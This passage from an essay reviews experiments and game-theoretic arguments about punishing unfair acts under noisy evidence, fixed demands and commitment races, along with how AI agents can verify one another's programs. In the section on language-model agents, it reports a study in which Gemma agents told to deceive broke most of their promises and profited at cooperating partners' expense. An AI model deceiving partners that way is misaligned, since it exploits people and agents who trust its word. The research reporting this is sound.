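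To find out which strategies scored well, they estimated how often subjects used each strategy and simulated each one against that mix. The table shows points per game at an error rate of 1/8. "Grim" means defecting forever after a single defection by either side, and "patient grim" means doing so only after two rounds in a row with a defection.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
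|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Patient grim | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

Where cooperation can be an equilibrium and punishment is permanent, waiting for a second bad round before punishing earns 0.63 to 3.91 points more (patient grim compared with grim). If the punishment lasts one round, waiting hardly matters at ratios of 2 and 2.5 and adds 0.66 points at a ratio of 4. This fits Lando's advice to reserve heavy penalties for strong evidence. The results are less clear about how long a punishment should last. At a ratio of 2, patient grim earned more than any other strategy that subjects used, although it never forgives. At a ratio of 4, where players lose more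 when cooperation breaks down, tit for two tats did best.

Noise can even make a patient but severe threat work better. Patient grim ends cooperation for good only after two bad rounds in a row, so without errors a player can safely defect once. With errors, defecting once is risky because the next round may go wrong by accident and trigger the punishment. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, patient grim is an equilibrium if the error rate is between 3.3% and 27.8%.

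Tit for two tats is not an equilibrium at any of the four ratios. A player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than any cooperative strategy at ratios of 2.5 and 4, but almost nobody tried this. Leniency was therefore profitable partly because so few opponents tried to exploit it. At a ratio of 1.5 it was not profitable, and constant defection earned the most.

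Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). They counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05, even if the effect was smaller.

### Moderate penalties did worst

Subjects in that experiment could punish only by defecting, so it cannot show what happens when harsher punishment is available. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) varied both the severity of punishment and the quality of the signal. Their 339 subjects played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 points and either kept them or gave them all to a group fund, which then paid 10 points to each member, including the giver. A player who kept the points therefore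 ended up 10 points better off than by giving, while the other two each missed out on 10.

In half the treatments, a player who contributed had a 10% chance of appearing in the records as a non-contributor. The records were always correct for players who kept their money. After seeing the records, players in some treatments could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Each point they spent took 3 points from the target under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment.

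A player's average profit is 20 points plus half the average contribution, minus the points that punishment destroys. So the reported averages show how much each treatment gained from contributions and lost to punishment.

| Treatment | Average contribution | Gain from contributions | Loss from punishment | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, no punishment | 5.59 | 2.80 | 0 | 22.80 |
| No noise, regular | 12.40 | 6.20 | 2.54 | 23.66 |
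| No noise, strong | 17.61 | 8.81 | 3.36 | 25.45 |
| Noise, no punishment | 4.04 | 2.02 | 0 | 22.02 |
| Noise, regular | 9.60 | 4.80 | 5.70 | 19.10 |
| Noise, strong | 16.04 | 8.02 | 4.54 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, profits rose as punishment became more severe. With noisy records, Ambrus and Greiner found a U-shaped relationship. Profits were lower with regular punishment than with none, while profits with strong punishment were about the same as with none and did not differ significantly. The difference between strong and regular punishment is statistically significant. The difference between regular and no punishment is significant in their regression but not in a simpler rank test.

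This gives some support to each side. A group that punishes under noise does better with heavy penalties than with moderate ones, as deterrence theory suggests. But under noise, heavy penalties lost their clear advantage over no penalties.

The deterrence inequality suggests that both kinds of punishment could have done much better. Not contributing gains a player 10 points but raises the chance of a bad record from 10% to 100%, so deterring it requires a punishment of 10/0.9, or about 11.1 points. If everyone contributed and each bad record led to exactly that loss, players would average about 28.5 points after deducting the points lost to false punishment. A 10% error rate alone therefore doesn't make punishment wasteful.

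With noise and regular punishment, subjects took about 6.7 points from players with a bad record and 1.2 from players with a good one. That difference is only half of what deterrence needs. With noise and strong punishment, they took 10.0 and 1.6, which comes closer. These differences explain only part of the result, because regular punishers differentiated even less between good and bad records when there was no noise, yet their groups did better.

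The rest may come from how people react to false punishment. Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors who lost points to punishment were less likely to contribute in the next round, and noise exposes more contributors to punishment. Contributors who had received a wrong record were more forgiving, but punishment still made them contribute less. Strong punishment weakened this reaction. It also raised the contribution rate to 80%, so about 29% of the bad records belonged to contributors, compared with about 8% under regular punishment.

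Profits were stable in the second half of the game, so a longer game would probably not have improved the results of regular punishment. Ambrus and Greiner also cite work by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, who varied the amount of noise instead of the severity of punishment and likewise found that punishment can reduce welfare when records are unreliable.

Changing who decides on punishment may help more than changing the penalty. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), a later experiment, found that letting groups vote on punishment raised cooperation and average payoffs with both accurate and noisy records. Voting helped mainly by reducing antisocial punishment, which is punishment of people who contributed.

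### Penalties of uncertain size

In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) showed players every contribution accurately but made the penalty unpredictable. They recruited 320 people online to play in groups of four, with new partners every round. Each player received 10 units and chose how much to put into a fund, which doubled the money and split it equally. Players could then pay to punish each other. In the control group, each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. In the noisiest treatment, it took a random amount between 0 and 6, again 3 on average.

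The results don't fit players who care only about average payoffs, who would treat the two cases alike, or players who dislike risk, who would fear the random penalty more.

| | Fixed penalty | Noisiest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff per round | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Chance that a player punishes someone | 35% | 53% |
| Average spending on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Average spending on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |

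Players would have averaged 10 units if nobody had contributed or punished. They did barely better than that when punishment carried a fixed penalty, and far worse when penalties were random. Even the mildest noise, with penalties between 2 and 4 units, reduced the share of players who contributed at least 8 units from 62% to 35%.

Salahshour and colleagues suggest that people resent a penalty that seems arbitrary and respond with spite, although they did not design the experiment to test this. They also note that people often take more risks when facing a loss, which would make an uncertain penalty a weaker deterrent. The few earlier studies of the question had found no such effects.

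The result is a reason for caution about graded rejection, which also makes the penalty random. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule refuses a $3 offer 29% of the time, and a proposer who cares about average payoffs loses nothing from the randomness itself. But a person whose offer is refused after seeing others have the same offer accepted may resent it. The experiment does not test this directly, because its punishers did not choose the randomness or announce a policy in advance.

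### Punishing by cutting ties

In larger groups, players may be able to stop dealing with a defector. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) put 384 students in Singapore into groups of 12. Each player chose one move per round and played it against everyone they had a tie with. Some pairs then saw each other's last five moves and could cut or form a tie. In the noisy treatments, the computer reversed 15% of moves, so the noise changed the moves themselves.

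| | Pairs that cooperate, no noise | With noise | Group's total points per round, no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties change slowly | 25.5% | 14.4% | 56 | −20 |
| Ties change quickly | 28.5% | 19.8% | 96 | 21 |

Players became more lenient under noise, as in the Harvard experiments, but here welfare also collapsed. When ties changed quickly, players were significantly less likely to cut off a neighbour who had cooperated at most once in five rounds, and more likely to offer such a player a new tie. They also retaliated less when their neighbours defected. Some took advantage of this by building a good record and then defecting. Players who had cooperated in the first round tended to cluster together when ties changed quickly, but this clustering disappeared under noise.

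The contrast arises partly because the players ignored different amounts of evidence. With 15% errors, a player who always means to cooperate makes at most one cooperative move in five only 0.2% of the time, compared with 84% for a player who always means to defect. Such a record is close to proof that the player means to defect, unlike the single defection that subjects at Harvard excused. Records in the middle are much weaker evidence. Exactly two cooperative moves out of five are about six times as likely from the constant defector as from the constant cooperator, and the ratio is reversed for exactly three.

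The case against the lenient players is weaker than it looks from these figures, because someone with a bad record may have been retaliating against other neighbours. Gallo and colleagues also did not vary leniency independently of noise, so they cannot tell how much of the lost welfare leniency caused. But cutting a tie hurts only the two players involved, while defecting in retaliation hurts every neighbour, so players who can cut ties have less reason to hold back from punishing once the evidence is strong.

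### Language-model agents

Language models have also played noisy repeated games, either by writing a strategy in advance or by choosing each move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The strategies then played 1,000-round matches, with and without a 10% chance that each move would be reversed.

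Under the basic prompt, noise reduced the payoff of Claude's cooperative strategies against each other from 2.99 points a round to 2.07, which is less than the 2.25 that players would average by tossing coins. The payoff of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only from 3.00 to 2.62. When the prompt instead described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, Claude's cooperative strategies scored 2.64 without noise and 2.51 with it. Willis and colleagues think this framing may have helped the model recognise that a hostile move could be an accident.

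They also simulated populations in which successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones. Noise generally made aggressive strategies more likely to take over, perhaps because it makes the case for retaliating against them less clear. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), again with 10% errors. Aggressive strategies took over more often under noise in all 12 combinations of model and prompt.

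If the three kinds of strategy start out equally common, the aggressive ones would win 33% of the time by chance. On average they won 13% of the time without noise and 29% with it, and they beat chance in only three of the 12 combinations. Noise therefore removed most of the penalty that the other strategies had imposed on aggression, but it did not usually give aggression an advantage.

Models that choose each move can be very unforgiving. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds with 10% errors. Agents told only to maximise their payoff went back to cooperating after only 9% of mutual defections. Their play most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, such as one that answers each defection with two. When the agents could send messages, they went back to cooperating after 22% of mutual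 defections.

Messages helped because most agents kept their word. Agents with the neutral instruction broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, but agents with instructions to deceive broke 84%. In the two-player game, a partner could respond by refusing to cooperate with a deceiver, but in a four-player game with a shared resource, the others could not exclude the deceiver. In that game, adding messages raised a single deceiver's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round and lowered the average for the three well-meaning agents from 2.14 to 1.38.

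Not every model keeps punishing after its opponent stops defecting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent in a game of competing outputs retaliated as soon as the experimenters made its opponent defect, then returned to cooperation when the opponent backed down. This was a single planned disturbance in an otherwise noiseless game, so the agent had no reason to treat the defection as an accident.

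One remedy is to build agents that estimate whether a defection was deliberate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) tested this with Bayesian agents rather than language models. An agent that judges one move at a time should excuse a defection if, before seeing the move, its confidence that the other side meant to cooperate was above 1 minus the error rate. With a 5% error rate, that threshold is 95%.

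At that error rate, two such agents cooperated more than two agents that treated every move as intentional. But when errors rose from 10% to 15%, their rate of mutual cooperation fell to 25%. Each agent's accidents reduced the other's trust until one retaliated on purpose, which the other correctly judged to be hostile. Against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, the agents kept their advantage and cooperation did not collapse. An agent that judges intentions well can therefore still end up in a feud if the other agent's intentions depend on how it judges the first agent's.

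Results from language models may not carry over to people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with earlier human experiments. People cooperate in 20–50% of prisoner's dilemma decisions across studies, but every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated.

### An experiment that could settle the question

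Ambrus and Greiner's experiment comes closest to a direct test, but even its noisy records were fairly good evidence, and the disagreement about severity matters most when the evidence is poor. The deterrence inequality gives the following predictions for their game with strong punishment, assuming the threat of the minimum severity persuades everyone to contribute.

| Chance that a contributor gets a bad record | Severity needed | Average payoff |
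|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 28.7 |
| 30% | 14.3 | 25.0 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 18.3 |

Players get 20 points each if nobody contributes or punishes, so punishment stops being worthwhile when about 46% of contributors get a bad record. An experiment could compare these three error rates and have a computer impose an announced penalty of 0, 5, 15 or 25 points after every bad record. Using a computer would separate people's reactions to severity from their choices about how severely to punish.

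The 30% condition would be the most informative. If deterrence theory is right, a penalty of 15 points should produce high contributions and leave players better off than a penalty of 5 or none. If false punishment makes contributors give up, as it sometimes did in Ambrus and Greiner's groups, heavier penalties would lower payoffs even though the theory predicts they are large enough to deter. At 50%, the inequality implies that it is best not to punish, so success with a heavy penalty there would mean that people are easier to deter than the theory assumes.

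A second set of treatments could apply the same amount of noise to the act or the penalty instead of the record. A third could impose the penalty only after two bad records in a row, with a larger penalty to make up for the delay. This third set would test whether combining patience with severity works as well as patient grim's results suggest.

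## Should accidents, fixed rules and deliberate choices be punished alike?

A noisy record can hide whether an unfair act was deliberate. Even when the punisher knows, because it saw a coin toss determine the act or because the other agent's rule is public, it must decide whether how the act came about should change its response. Deterrence gives little reason to punish a genuine accident, and people mostly punish accidents less than deliberate acts. Fixed rules are harder to judge, because someone may have chosen the rule in the hope that others would give in to it.

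### Offers that nobody chose

Blount (1995) asked responders in an ultimatum game for the lowest amount they would accept. The offer came from the other player, a neutral third party or a random device, and the responder's decision affected the other player's earnings in every case, according to *There's Something about a Fair Split* (Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn, 2012). Responders would accept less from a random device than from the other player.

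Another approach is to keep the offer the same and vary the proposer's alternative. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003), the proposer could keep 8 points and give 2, or choose one other split. When the other split was even, 44% of responders rejected the 8/2 offer, compared with 9% when it was 10/0. *On the Nature of Reciprocity* (Nicklisch and Wolff, 2011) reports a rejection rate of 18% when the proposer had no alternative.

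Radke and colleagues point out that this does not prove responders care about intentions. Responders who see that they could have had 5 points may simply be disappointed with 2. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, separated the two explanations. They repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students, then told another 45 that a coin toss would choose between the two splits.

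| Alternative to 8/2 | Rejections if the proposer chooses | Rejections if a coin chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 33% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% |
| None | 14% | 22% |

When an even split was possible, the coin toss significantly reduced rejections. Radke and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction when a computer chose on the proposer's behalf. Rejections fell from 52% to 42.5% if the alternative was an even split, and did not change measurably otherwise. Disappointment therefore explains some rejections, and perceived intentions explain others. In both experiments the offers really came from a computer, but the subjects believed that other people were involved.

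Most of this pattern fits what deterrence requires. A proposer who picks 8/2 over an even split gains 3 points if the offer is accepted and loses all 8 if it is rejected, so responders have to reject at least 37.5% of the time to remove the gain. They rejected at least that often in both experiments where the proposer chose. When the only alternative is 10/0, 8/2 is the kinder choice, and rejecting it would only encourage proposers to choose 10/0. The exception is the coin toss, where more than a third of responders gave up 2 points to punish a proposer who hadn't chosen the offer.

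### Deliberate taking and dice

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher saw two problems with Blount's experiment. When people made the offers, every subject decided as both proposer and responder before learning which role counted, but those who faced the random device decided only as responders. In one condition, subjects also believed they faced proposers who did not exist. Their 2008 paper, *Testing theories of fairness*, avoided both problems by having 112 students in Zurich play a different game.

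Two players started with 12 points each. The first could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second could then send points back or spend points to punish, with each point spent taking 3 from the first player. In one condition, the first player decided how much to take or give. In the other, an experimenter rolled dice in front of the second player to decide this, with the odds set to match the choices people had made in an earlier experiment.

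| Points taken | Average loss to the taker if it chose | Average loss if dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.09 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 6.91 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 5.97 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 0.57 |

In every row, a player who chose to take points lost more than it took, but never by much more than 2 points, so the punishment was enough to deter taking without being much harsher. When a dice roll decided the move, players mostly did not punish it, and 30% of them neither rewarded nor punished anything, whereas everyone rewarded or punished at least some deliberate choices.

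The players chose a response to every possible move before learning which one had happened. A referee suggested that people might get angry at a bad roll only when they experience it. If so, the experiment's results overstate how much intentions matter.

### Good intentions and bad luck

In these experiments, either a person or chance determined the outcome. Charness and Levine (2004), in *The Road to Hell*, combined the two in an experimental labour market with 244 students. A firm chose to pay a worker $4 or $8, and a coin toss then raised or lowered the wage by $2. A $6 wage could therefore result from a generous firm and bad luck, or a mean firm and good luck. Workers saw both the firm's choice and the coin toss, and could then spend $1 to raise or lower the firm's earnings by $4.

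In the second version of the experiment, whatever the worker gained from the coin toss came from the firm, so each side's amount was the same in both $6 cases.

| Firm chose | Worker received | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2 | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | $6 | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | $6 | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | $10 | 5% | 58% |

A worker's luck hardly affected punishment but did affect rewards, perhaps because workers who had just lost $2 to the firm saw less need to give it more. In the first version, where the coin affected only the worker's pay, workers who received $6 punished 19% of the firms that had chosen the low wage and 3% of those that had chosen the high one. The published paper, *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007), likewise reports strong reactions to intentions and weaker ones to outcomes.

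By the deterrence inequality, a worker who knows what the firm chose can deter the low wage with a smaller punishment. Paying the low wage gains the firm $4, so a worker who sees the choice can cancel that gain by taking $4 from the firm every time. A worker who sees only the final wage can't tell from $6 which wage the firm chose, and can punish without risk of hitting a firm that chose the high wage only when the final wage is $2. Because a low wage choice leads to $2 only half the time, the worker would have to take $8 each time, twice what the experiment allowed. In practice, even the workers who knew the firm's choice punished too rarely to cancel the gain. In the first version, firms earned an average of $7.47 when they paid the low wage and $5.91 when they paid the high one.

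Some experiments find weaker effects. Charness and Levine cite two by Bolton and colleagues that found no sign of people rewarding good intentions, and only slight, statistically insignificant signs of them punishing bad ones. The previous section's noisy games with language models did not vary whether a person or chance chose an unfair act. An experimenter could test whether this matters to a model by giving it the same 8/2 offer and changing only the stated alternative, or who or what picked the offer.

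An accident may also result from an earlier choice about how careful to be. As Falk and colleagues note, criminal law accounts for this by treating reckless and negligent acts separately from deliberate ones. Suppose an agent can cut its accident rate from 20% to 5% by spending 1 point a round on care. By the deterrence inequality, a penalty of 1/0.15, or about 6.7 points per accident, makes the care worthwhile. A careful agent still loses about 0.33 points a round to penalties on average. If the agent cannot affect its accident rate, the same penalty does not reduce accidents.

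### Rejecting a forced offer to send a message

In a third experiment, Güney and Newell let players meet again and learn about each other's past decisions. The rejection rate did not change significantly when the proposer had a real choice, but it rose from 14% to 49% when 8/2 was the only possible offer. It was highest when a responder met a new partner, at 74% in the first round and 62% in the third.

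Afterwards, responders said they were warning proposers not to make such an offer again. Punishing a forced offer can therefore be rational, since the same proposer may have more choice next time. Similarly, an incumbent in Milgrom and Roberts's model fights entrants that would enter regardless, to deter later entry.

### The field and the robot

Yudkowsky gives two examples of unfair treatment by something that cannot change its behaviour. A field may yield too little grain for the farmer's work, but refusing the harvest would not improve the soil. Refusing a robot programmed to demand $9 out of every $10 would not change its demand either. But whoever built the robot may have chosen $9 because they expected others to give in to a machine that cannot be persuaded.

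Suppose the builder could have had an even split instead. If the other agent gives in with probability p, the builder expects 9p from the robot and 5 without it. The robot is worth building only if

9p > 5, or p > 5/9.

An agent that gives in slightly less than 5/9 of the time, or about 55%, therefore removes the gain from building such robots. Graded rejection sets the same limit for a $1 offer, but here the policy influences the builder's decision, since nothing can influence the robot's.

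This resistance is wasted if nobody built the robot to exploit others, for example if its maker copied an outdated price list. The other agent would get $1 per encounter by always giving in, but gets $0.56 on average by giving in 5/9 of the time, a loss of $0.44. The robot's innocent owner loses $4 per encounter on average.

The choice therefore depends on how many people would build such robots if it paid. The other agent saves $4 for each would-be builder who settles for an even split instead of building one, and loses $0.44 in each encounter with an innocent robot. Resisting is worthwhile if there is more than one would-be builder for every nine innocent robots. The same calculation for other demands gives the following figures.

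| Robot demands | Give in less than | Agent loses if robot is innocent | Owner loses if robot is innocent | Would-be builders per 100 innocent robots that justify resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $0.67 | $1 | 67 |
| $7 | 71% | $0.86 | $2 | 43 |
| $8 | 63% | $0.75 | $3 | 25 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.44 | $4 | 11 |

(The last column counts only the agent's own losses, and assumes that would-be builders know its policy and respond to it.)

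Even a slight suspicion justifies resisting an extreme demand, because accepting it brings so little. Resisting a moderate fixed demand should require stronger suspicion.

Resistance is harder to justify when refusing does severe damage to the one who refuses. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gains 2 on average. Someone might instead build a car that never swerves, to gain more than the coin toss offers. A driver who swerves for such cars only about 97% of the time removes that gain, and saves 3 points for each builder deterred. But if the car wasn't built for that purpose, the driver loses an average of 2.8 points more per encounter than by always swerving, because of the occasional crashes. Resistance is then worthwhile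 only if would-be builders are nearly as common as innocent cars.

### Why leniency rewards rigidity

If an agent bargains firmly with flexible opponents but gives in to simple machines, a flexible opponent that can rewrite its own program has a reason to turn itself into a simple machine. This requires no deception, because afterwards the opponent really cannot yield. The argument for resisting its demand is that the agent should respond the same way whether or not the opponent can still change the demand.

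Experiments on people suggest this incentive is real. In Güney and Newell's first experiment, a proposer who chose 8/2 over an even split could expect 3.2 points, because 60% of responders rejected the offer. A proposer who could only offer 8/2 could expect 6.9, more than the 5 from an even split. A proposer would therefore gain by giving up the option of an even split, if responders were then as lenient as they are when that option never existed. Falk and colleagues see similar reasoning in politics and business, where leaders defend unpopular decisions by saying "there is no alternative".

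Responders might be less forgiving if they saw the proposer remove the fair option. In these experiments, the experimenters removed it and gained nothing from the responders' leniency. Yudkowsky thinks a responder should accept $2 if the experimenter has forbidden higher offers, but should reject many $2 offers that a proposer chose freely.

### Representatives without authority

A negotiator can get the advantages of rigidity without becoming rigid itself by sending a representative who has no power to change the terms. Companies do this when they hire customer service staff to turn away complaints and never pass them to a manager. The clerk may be sincerely sympathetic but unable to help. A customer who considers only the clerk will conclude that arguing is pointless and leave, as the company intended.

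A customer who wants to deter unfair offers needs to influence whoever decided what the representative could offer. If a refused deal costs that person money, they have a reason to allow better terms next time. Punishing the representative does not give them that reason unless the company bears some of the loss. A negotiator can also send a representative for innocent reasons, such as saving time, so the representative's lack of authority does not prove bad faith. It is more suspicious if the company withholds authority to make concessions but lets the same staff agree to terms in its favour.

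A negotiator that can bind itself does not need a representative, because it can decide in advance which terms to accept and act on that decision when an offer arrives.

### Hurrying to commit first

If agents always give in to fixed demands, each has a reason to fix its own demand before it learns the other's. This is called a commitment race. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and each must decide whether to commit to demanding $9 without knowing what the other will do. If only one commits, it gets $9 and the other accepts $1. If neither commits, they split the money evenly. If both commit, they get nothing.

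Let y be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing brings 9(1 − y) on average, and waiting brings 5(1 − y) + y. These are equal when y is 80%, and committing is better when y is lower. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each therefore commits 80% of the time, so both commit and get nothing in 64% of cases. Each expects $1.80, compared with $5 from an even split.

Now suppose that an uncommitted agent gives in to a $9 demand only 5/9 of the time. Committing then brings 5(1 − y), and waiting brings the same amount plus a little more whenever the other side has committed. Neither side gains by committing first, so there is no race to commit. Supporters of resistance conclude that an agent can learn about the other side's commitment without being exploited, as long as it does not treat the commitment as a reason to give in more often.

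This depends on the agents knowing how others will respond. Suppose 10% of counterparts commit early. If just 1.5% of the rest always give in, committing becomes profitable again. The resisting agents can protect themselves better by giving in less often. If they give in only half the time, committing isn't profitable until about 12% of the rest always give in, but each encounter with an innocent robot costs the resisters $0.50 instead of $0.44.

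### The case against a fixed policy of resistance

A policy of resisting no matter what the other side has done is itself a commitment, and the other side can reason the same way. DiGiovanni raised this objection to graded rejection. If a threatener is as firm as its target, the target refuses its $9 demand 44% of the time, and between them they lose an average of $4.44 per encounter.

Supporters of resistance often recommend "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what the other side did. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that such agents can avoid foolish commitments, such as those made only because they overlooked a fair solution. But each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decision depends on the other's. Two agents that ignore each other's demands are in the same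 position as the two drivers, and each may go straight if it expects the other to swerve.

The target may have an advantage, because potential targets can support one another by all refusing. But the threatener may have advantages too. A state that punishes crime, for example, has many other people to deter, so it has good reason to imprison even an offender who announces that threats never influence them.

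The policy must therefore depend on beliefs about the agents one is likely to meet. A supporter of resistance can accept this, since the calculation about would-be builders already relies on such beliefs. But those beliefs must include the builders who would appear if the policy changed, and one may not learn about them from experience.

Suppose that in 100 encounters an agent meets 80 fair counterparts, 10 innocent $9 robots and 10 people who would build such a robot if it paid. If the agent always gives in, it gets $420 in total. If it resists, the builders offer even splits and it gets about $456. Every robot it then meets is innocent, so an agent that judges its policy only by those robots will stop resisting too soon. It would gain about $4 at first by giving in to them, but lose $40 once the builders noticed.

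### Was the rule chosen because others would give in?

Refusing an unfair offer makes sense if someone chose the counterpart's apparent decision procedure in anticipation of the response, because giving in would reward that choice. Otherwise, refusing achieves nothing unless others are watching. This holds whether the counterpart is a person or a machine, and however rigid it is.

One test is whether the counterpart would act the same way if nobody ever gave in. A lender that repossesses a house after missed payments does so to recover its money, and would do it even if the warning never persuaded anyone to pay. A landlord likewise gains by evicting a tenant who doesn't pay, because someone else can rent the home. A borrower or tenant who ignores these warnings on principle has mistaken ordinary self-interest for a threat. By contrast, if everyone refused a robot that demands $9, nobody would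 build one to make money.

Several kinds of evidence can help to answer the question:

- **Timing.** A rule that someone adopted before they could have known how others would respond is less likely to be an attempt at exploitation.
- **Selectivity.** A natural obstacle affects everyone alike, but a designed one may appear mainly where people are known to give in. A company might, for example, send staff without authority only to customers who rarely complain to a manager.
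- **Beneficiaries.** If nobody profits when others give in, nobody had a reason to design the rule for that purpose.
- **Response to policy.** If rigid demands become more common after responders grow lenient, some people are probably choosing them strategically.

An experiment could test the last of these. Proposers could pay a small fee to remove the option of an even split, and responders could learn whether the proposer or the experimenter had removed it. If responders treated both cases alike, proposers should start paying the fee. If responders rejected more offers from proposers who had removed the option themselves, paying the fee would stop being worthwhile.

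Evidence of innocence loses its value if a builder can easily fake it. Suppose a robot with a convincing innocent history costs c dollars more per encounter to build than one without. The other agent can then give in to robots with such a history up to a proportion

(5 + c)/9

of the time without making the fake worthwhile. If faking is free, the history justifies no extra leniency. At $2 the agent can give in 78% of the time, which halves its loss to innocent robots, and at $4 it can always give in.

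Reading the robot's program can show that it will refuse anything less than $9, but may not show why it was built that way. A builder who hoped the other side would give in could have written the same code as one who never considered the other side.

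## How much can one AI agent verify about another?

To judge why another agent chose a rule, an agent must first know the rule. Program equilibrium assumes it can read the rule in the other agent's code, while the other approaches assume it can see only the other agent's behavior. Which assumption fits AI agents better depends on what one agent can verify about another before acting.

### Obstacles to reading a program

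By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. For any checker that always predicts whether a program will cooperate, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the prediction. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, cite the theorem as a practical obstacle to program equilibrium. An agent can still verify some programs, so a fair agent has a reason to submit one that is simple enough to check. But a punisher that treats every program it cannot verify as hostile will punish fair agents whose programs are too complicated to verify.

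When proofs have a length limit, a failed search can also be misleading. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a game between FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. They proved that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for any length limit they share.

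The proof relies on the programs being mirror images. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in one program produces the other, and the same swap turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

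CupodBot was going to cooperate, so FairBot's defection is a false punishment, and raising the shared limit does not prevent it. CupodBot, in turn, fails to detect that FairBot will defect. In other cases, nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. For example, one program in the paper cooperates with everything except CupodBot. To cooperate with that program, FairBot would have to prove that the program's own search fails, and whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on an open problem in logic.

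Neural networks are even harder to read. Their behaviour depends on weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lin and colleagues note that these have no clear structure and that different weights can represent the same behaviour. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, add that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one would need an input as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Lin and colleagues propose writing each agent's policy as source code and using a language model to interpret it, but this helps only if the agent runs that code.

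### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues model agents with partial knowledge of each other. Each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. An adapted FairBot adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it if they were told exactly which program they faced. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution.

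For example, suppose the belief is 50% that the other program is another FairBot, 35% that it is an unconditional cooperator and 15% that it is a defector. The first two add up to 85%, so a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates and one with a caution of 0.9 defects. Unlike the original FairBot, the program with a caution of 0.8 would then cooperate with a defector 15% of the time.

A simple case shows how much caution is worth having. Suppose a share w of possible opponents cooperates exactly when it foresees cooperation, and the rest always defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating brings 3w on average. Defecting brings 1, because both kinds of opponent then defect. Cooperating therefore pays when

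3w ≥ 1,

or when at least a third of possible opponents are conditional cooperators. If only 10% are, the agent needs evidence that is at least 4.5 times as likely to come from a conditional cooperator as from a defector. If only 1% are, the evidence has to be about 50 times as likely.

This assumes that conditional cooperators always foresee correctly. If they are right with probability a, they sometimes defect against a cooperator and sometimes cooperate with a defector, and the condition becomes

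w(7a − 4) ≥ 1.

| Accuracy of conditional cooperators, a | Share of them needed, w |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 71% | 100% |

If foresight is less than about 71% accurate, defecting scores higher than cooperating even when every opponent is a conditional cooperator. Unconditional cooperators also favor defecting, because a defector gets 5 from each of them. If they make up 20% of opponents and foresight is perfect, the share of conditional cooperators needed for cooperating to match defecting rises from 33% to 40%.

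### When no punishment can work

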